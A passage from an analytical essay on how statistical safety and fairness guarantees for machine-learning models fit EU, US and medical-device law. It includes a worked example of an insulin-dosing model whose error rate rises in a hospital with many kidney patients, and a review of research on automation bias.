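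Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout a system's life, including by testing the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set beforehand. A constraint with a stated δ fits that wording closely and could satisfy the testing requirement if the limit suits the system's purpose. It wouldn't cover the rest of Article 9, which includes foreseeable misuse and risks that come to light after sale. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider has to declare the accuracy in the instructions. A guarantee supplies a figure to declare, but only for the population in the test data.

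Nobody can yet say officially whether 0.05 is strict enough for insulin. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised technical standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but preparation of those standards has been delayed, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the delay as one reason for its changes. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already protects people equally well. A medical device vendor may therefore have to comply mainly with device law.

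A guarantee changes almost none of the deployer's duties under Article 26. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer controls the input data, it must also make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. A hospital must therefore still monitor a certified system, though the vendor's certificate can help it decide what to monitor.

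Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. This could surprise a hospital that buys a dosing model and retrains it on its own patients' data with a Seldonian algorithm. The retrained model may be safer for those patients, but the hospital may have taken on all the provider's duties, including the testing and paperwork it had paid the vendor to do.

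The designer, who does most of the new work in Thomas and colleagues' proposal, hardly appears in the Act. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with the companies that supply tools for it, but suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are generally exempt. A research group that releases a learning algorithm under such a licence therefore has few duties under the Act, and the company that builds a product with it has to make sure the algorithm works.

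The 2026 changes make it easier to use fairness constraints that depend on sensitive data. To limit a gap between ethnic groups, for example, the user needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a special legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the extension of this basis among the main changes. The basis now also covers deployers and other kinds of AI system, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

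A new ban shows that the law can require something close to a limit on the probability of certain outputs. From 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, it will be illegal to supply or use systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the recitals, a system not intended for this is still banned if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A confidence bound on the rate of banned images would be useful evidence. But the provider also has to consider people who try to get around the safeguards, and a random sample of ordinary requests provides little information about them.

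**Liability for injuries** comes from a different law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data caused by a defect. The claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness, so the manufacturer can't defend itself by citing a guarantee as evidence of care.

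A guarantee may matter to whether the product was defective, which depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect. If a vendor advertises a 2% limit on the rate of harm and the true rate is 3%, the advertised limit helps an injured patient argue that the product was defective. If the true rate is within the limit, the vendor can compare the injury to a known side effect, though a court could still decide that 2% was too high.

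The directive generally excuses a manufacturer if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. A chance failure within the guarantee's allowed probability δ would probably not qualify, because a larger test could have revealed the problem. Free software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, which again protects many designers. The directive doesn't cover discrimination by itself, so a rejected job applicant would need to rely on another law.

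### American law

Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A statistical guarantee, such as a tested limit on the difference between groups, might have been strong evidence of such care. The state replaced the act in May 2026, before it took effect. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

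Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the remaining duties as transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review. They apply when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about someone, such as whether they get a job. A guarantee satisfies none of these duties, because a company must give a rejected applicant information and a review however it trained its model. The start date is 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says that it depends on the attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it.

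New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group and divides each rate by the highest one, and the employer has to publish a summary. A Seldonian algorithm can limit this kind of ratio, which would improve the published figures. But it can't replace the audit, because the law requires an independent auditor and sets no passing score that a guarantee could meet.

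Compliance seems to be poor. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants that the law requires. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their tool is not covered. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller's office reviewed 32 companies that the city's enforcement agency had already checked. The agency had found one problem, and the auditors found at least 17 possible ones.

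*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a software provider can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley claims that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 a federal court in California ruled that Workday itself could be liable as the employers' agent. In 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The rulings let the case go ahead but did not decide whether the software discriminated.

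A claim of this type doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate, so evidence of good intentions doesn't defeat it. A certified limit on the difference in selection rates would be more relevant, because it bears on whether there was a difference. But Workday's customers receive different applicants, and a limit that holds for all of them together could fail for one employer. The employer can also defend a difference by showing that the test relates to the job, which a fairness guarantee doesn't help to show.

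US law also restricts how a user may repair a model. Since 1991 it has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cutoffs based on race or sex. The separate lines for groups A and B in the résumé example would probably break this rule if the groups were men and women. A single line trained under a fairness constraint uses group membership only during training, and how a court would treat it is less clear.

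Medical device regulation has the legal procedure that best fits a guarantee. Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will retrain and test the software, and what the risks are. It can then release updates that follow the plan without applying again.

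A Seldonian safety test could be the test in such a plan. The limit and δ would be the criteria for accepting an update, and if the algorithm returned NSF, the manufacturer would keep the approved version. The plan would also have to say how δ is divided among updates, or the total risk would grow with every release. Here a guarantee could help satisfy a duty, but only because the FDA had reviewed the constraint, the data and the test beforehand.

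### A hospital and its dosing model

Suppose a vendor starts selling an insulin-dosing model in the EU in 2027. The vendor certifies, with δ = 0.05, that at most 2% of patients will have severe low blood sugar during their hospital stay. In its safety test, 60 of 4,000 patients did, which gives an upper bound of about 1.9% on the rate. A hospital buys the model and uses it on 1,000 patients. Thirty-four of them have severe low blood sugar, and one is left with brain damage.

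The vendor can't plausibly attribute the hospital's result to the 5% of cases it warned about. With 34 cases in 1,000, the hospital can be 95% confident that its true rate is at least 2.5%. A model with that rate among the vendor's patients would have passed the vendor's test about once in 10,000 tries, so even a few dozen hidden attempts wouldn't explain the result. Bad luck within δ could explain a model slightly over the limit, since one with a true rate of 2.1% would pass about 2% of the time.

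That leaves an error in the test, a difference in how the model is used, or a difference in patients. The hospital should also check that it counts severe lows the same way, because a ward that measures blood sugar more often will find more of them. Suppose the counting is the same, and the hospital then separates its patients by kidney function. Failing kidneys clear insulin slowly, so a normal dose can be too much.

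| Patients | Severe lows in the vendor's test | Severe lows at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Severe kidney disease | 24 of 400 (6%) | 29 of 480 (6%) |
| All others | 36 of 3,600 (1%) | 5 of 520 (1%) |
| Total | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 34 of 1,000 (3.4%) |

The model works as it did in the vendor's test, but the hospital has a large dialysis unit. At these rates, the model exceeds its limit wherever more than 20% of patients have severe kidney disease. The designer of the learning algorithm did nothing wrong, because the guarantee covered the vendor's population and held for it.

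Whether the vendor or the hospital is more to blame depends on what the vendor disclosed. If its instructions included the first column of the table, the hospital could have worked out the 20% figure before treating anyone. If they included only "at most 2%, with 95% confidence", the hospital could not have worked it out, and most of the blame belongs to the vendor. The hospital would still be at fault for not asking who was in the test, and for not noticing sooner that nearly all the severe lows were in one group of patients. The nurse who gave the injection had none of these figures and should not be blamed for following the dose on the screen.

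The patient's legal claim must also establish that the model caused the injury. Suppose the patient had kidney disease, and that 4% of such patients had severe lows when doctors chose the doses, compared with 6% with the model. About four of every six patients harmed with the model would have been harmed anyway, so these rates alone show only that the probability that it caused the injury is at least one third. A court that asks whether the model more likely than not caused the injury would need more evidence. The logs may provide it by showing which dose the model suggested and what the doctors' protocol would have given.

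The patient could sue the vendor under the new directive without proving carelessness, because the vendor put the model on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the case is too complex for the patient to prove and the claim is likely to be right. A claim against the hospital would normally depend on national medical negligence law. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not yet apply, and even after August 2028 a grace period could exempt a model already on the market unless its design changed significantly.

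### Do guarantees make deployers check less?

No published study appears to have tested whether a guarantee makes people rely too much on a model, but there is evidence that they rely too much on other kinds of automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for very experienced radiologists. If ten correct suggestions can have this effect, a certificate might well have it too.

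Misreading the guarantee could add to the problem. Someone who takes "95% confidence" to mean that each dose is 95% safe, or that the model is safe everywhere, will see little reason to monitor the model. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, but the 2026 changes require them only to take measures to support that understanding.

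A guarantee also gives the deployer something definite to check against. Without the 2% limit, the hospital would have had no agreed figure to compare its 34 severe lows with. Checking less can also be sensible if the earlier checks could not have found much. A hospital with 200 patients a year that tests for a rate above 2%, at 95% confidence, would detect a doubling to 4% only about 55% of the time. It would do better to trust the vendor's test of 4,000 patients for the overall rate and focus on checking whether its own patients are similar to those in the test.

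People may check more or less carefully depending on who answers for mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors from over-relying on it when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is a reason to keep the hospital responsible even when the vendor provides a certificate. It is a weaker reason to hold the nurse responsible, because a nurse who sees one dose at a time can't detect a rate of 3.4%, however carefully they check.
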